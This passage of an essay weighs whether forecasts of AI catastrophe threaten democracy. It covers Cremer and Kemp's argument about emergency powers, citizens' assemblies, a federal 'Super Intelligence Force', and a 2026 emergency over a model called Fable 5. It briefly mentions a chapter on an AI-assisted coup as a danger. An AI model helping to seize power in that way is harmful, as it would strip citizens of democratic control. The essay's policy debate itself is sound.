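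Public participation can give citizens a say in whether to accept the risks. On October 4 Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force", which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the force will coordinate with consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as AI companies. Such consultation leaves the decision with officials. Taiwan's online assembly on fake advertisements went further, because its proposals led to a law, but it dealt with a harm its members had seen firsthand.

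### Rule by experts

The broadest objection is that forecasts of catastrophe themselves endanger democracy. Cremer and Kemp argue that governments use great threats to justify emergency powers, which then outlast the emergency, a pattern they call the "Stomp Reflex". The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and relied on it for years of mass surveillance. Fear of nuclear war led the country to give its presidents sole authority to launch nuclear weapons and to adopt unprecedented military secrecy. Cremer and Kemp argue that if the feared event is human extinction, officials could justify almost anything.

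Cremer and Kemp also object to who makes the forecasts. Most scholars of human extinction work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and a few very rich donors fund much of the research. Cremer later wrote, in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, that she and Kemp had lost collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish the paper and whether funders might turn against them. ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement closely tied to the field.) Cremer and Kemp think it unsafe for such a uniform group to steer powerful decision-makers directly. They cite research suggesting that diverse groups solve hard problems better than groups whose members are more expert but alike, and they want citizens' assemblies to judge proposed policies.

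Some of their evidence is too weak to support their argument. They cite a study that found more deaths from natural disasters under governments with more emergency provisions, even after adjusting for severity. But a state with poor rescue services might both write more emergency provisions and lose more people. The nuclear example comes from one country.

Critics of the paper replied that people with many different moral views want to prevent catastrophe, so the field doesn't depend on the values of a narrow group. They added that a small community can reasonably specialize in a subject others neglect. This second argument addresses the complaint about research better than the complaint about policy, because specializing in a danger doesn't give anyone the right to decide what others should give up to avoid it.

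Cremer and Kemp accept that the case for studying catastrophe "has been made". Their main target is a school of thought that values a high-tech future with enormous numbers of people. A chapter on an AI-assisted coup does not depend on that philosophy. They would have reason to welcome such a chapter, because it treats the abuse of emergency powers as one of the dangers.

The events of 2026 support the fear of emergency powers more than the fear of experts. Officials imposed the restrictions on Fable 5, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders later disputed the justification for them. The emergency arose from a software flaw and involved no forecast of extinction.

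A citizens' assembly could not have decided what to do about Fable 5 on the evening of June 12, and some of the evidence may have been too sensitive to show its members. Elections are not a sufficient safeguard either, since an elected Congress passed the Patriot Act. An assembly would have to meet before an emergency and recommend which powers a government may use over AI, who must see the government's evidence, and when those powers lapse.
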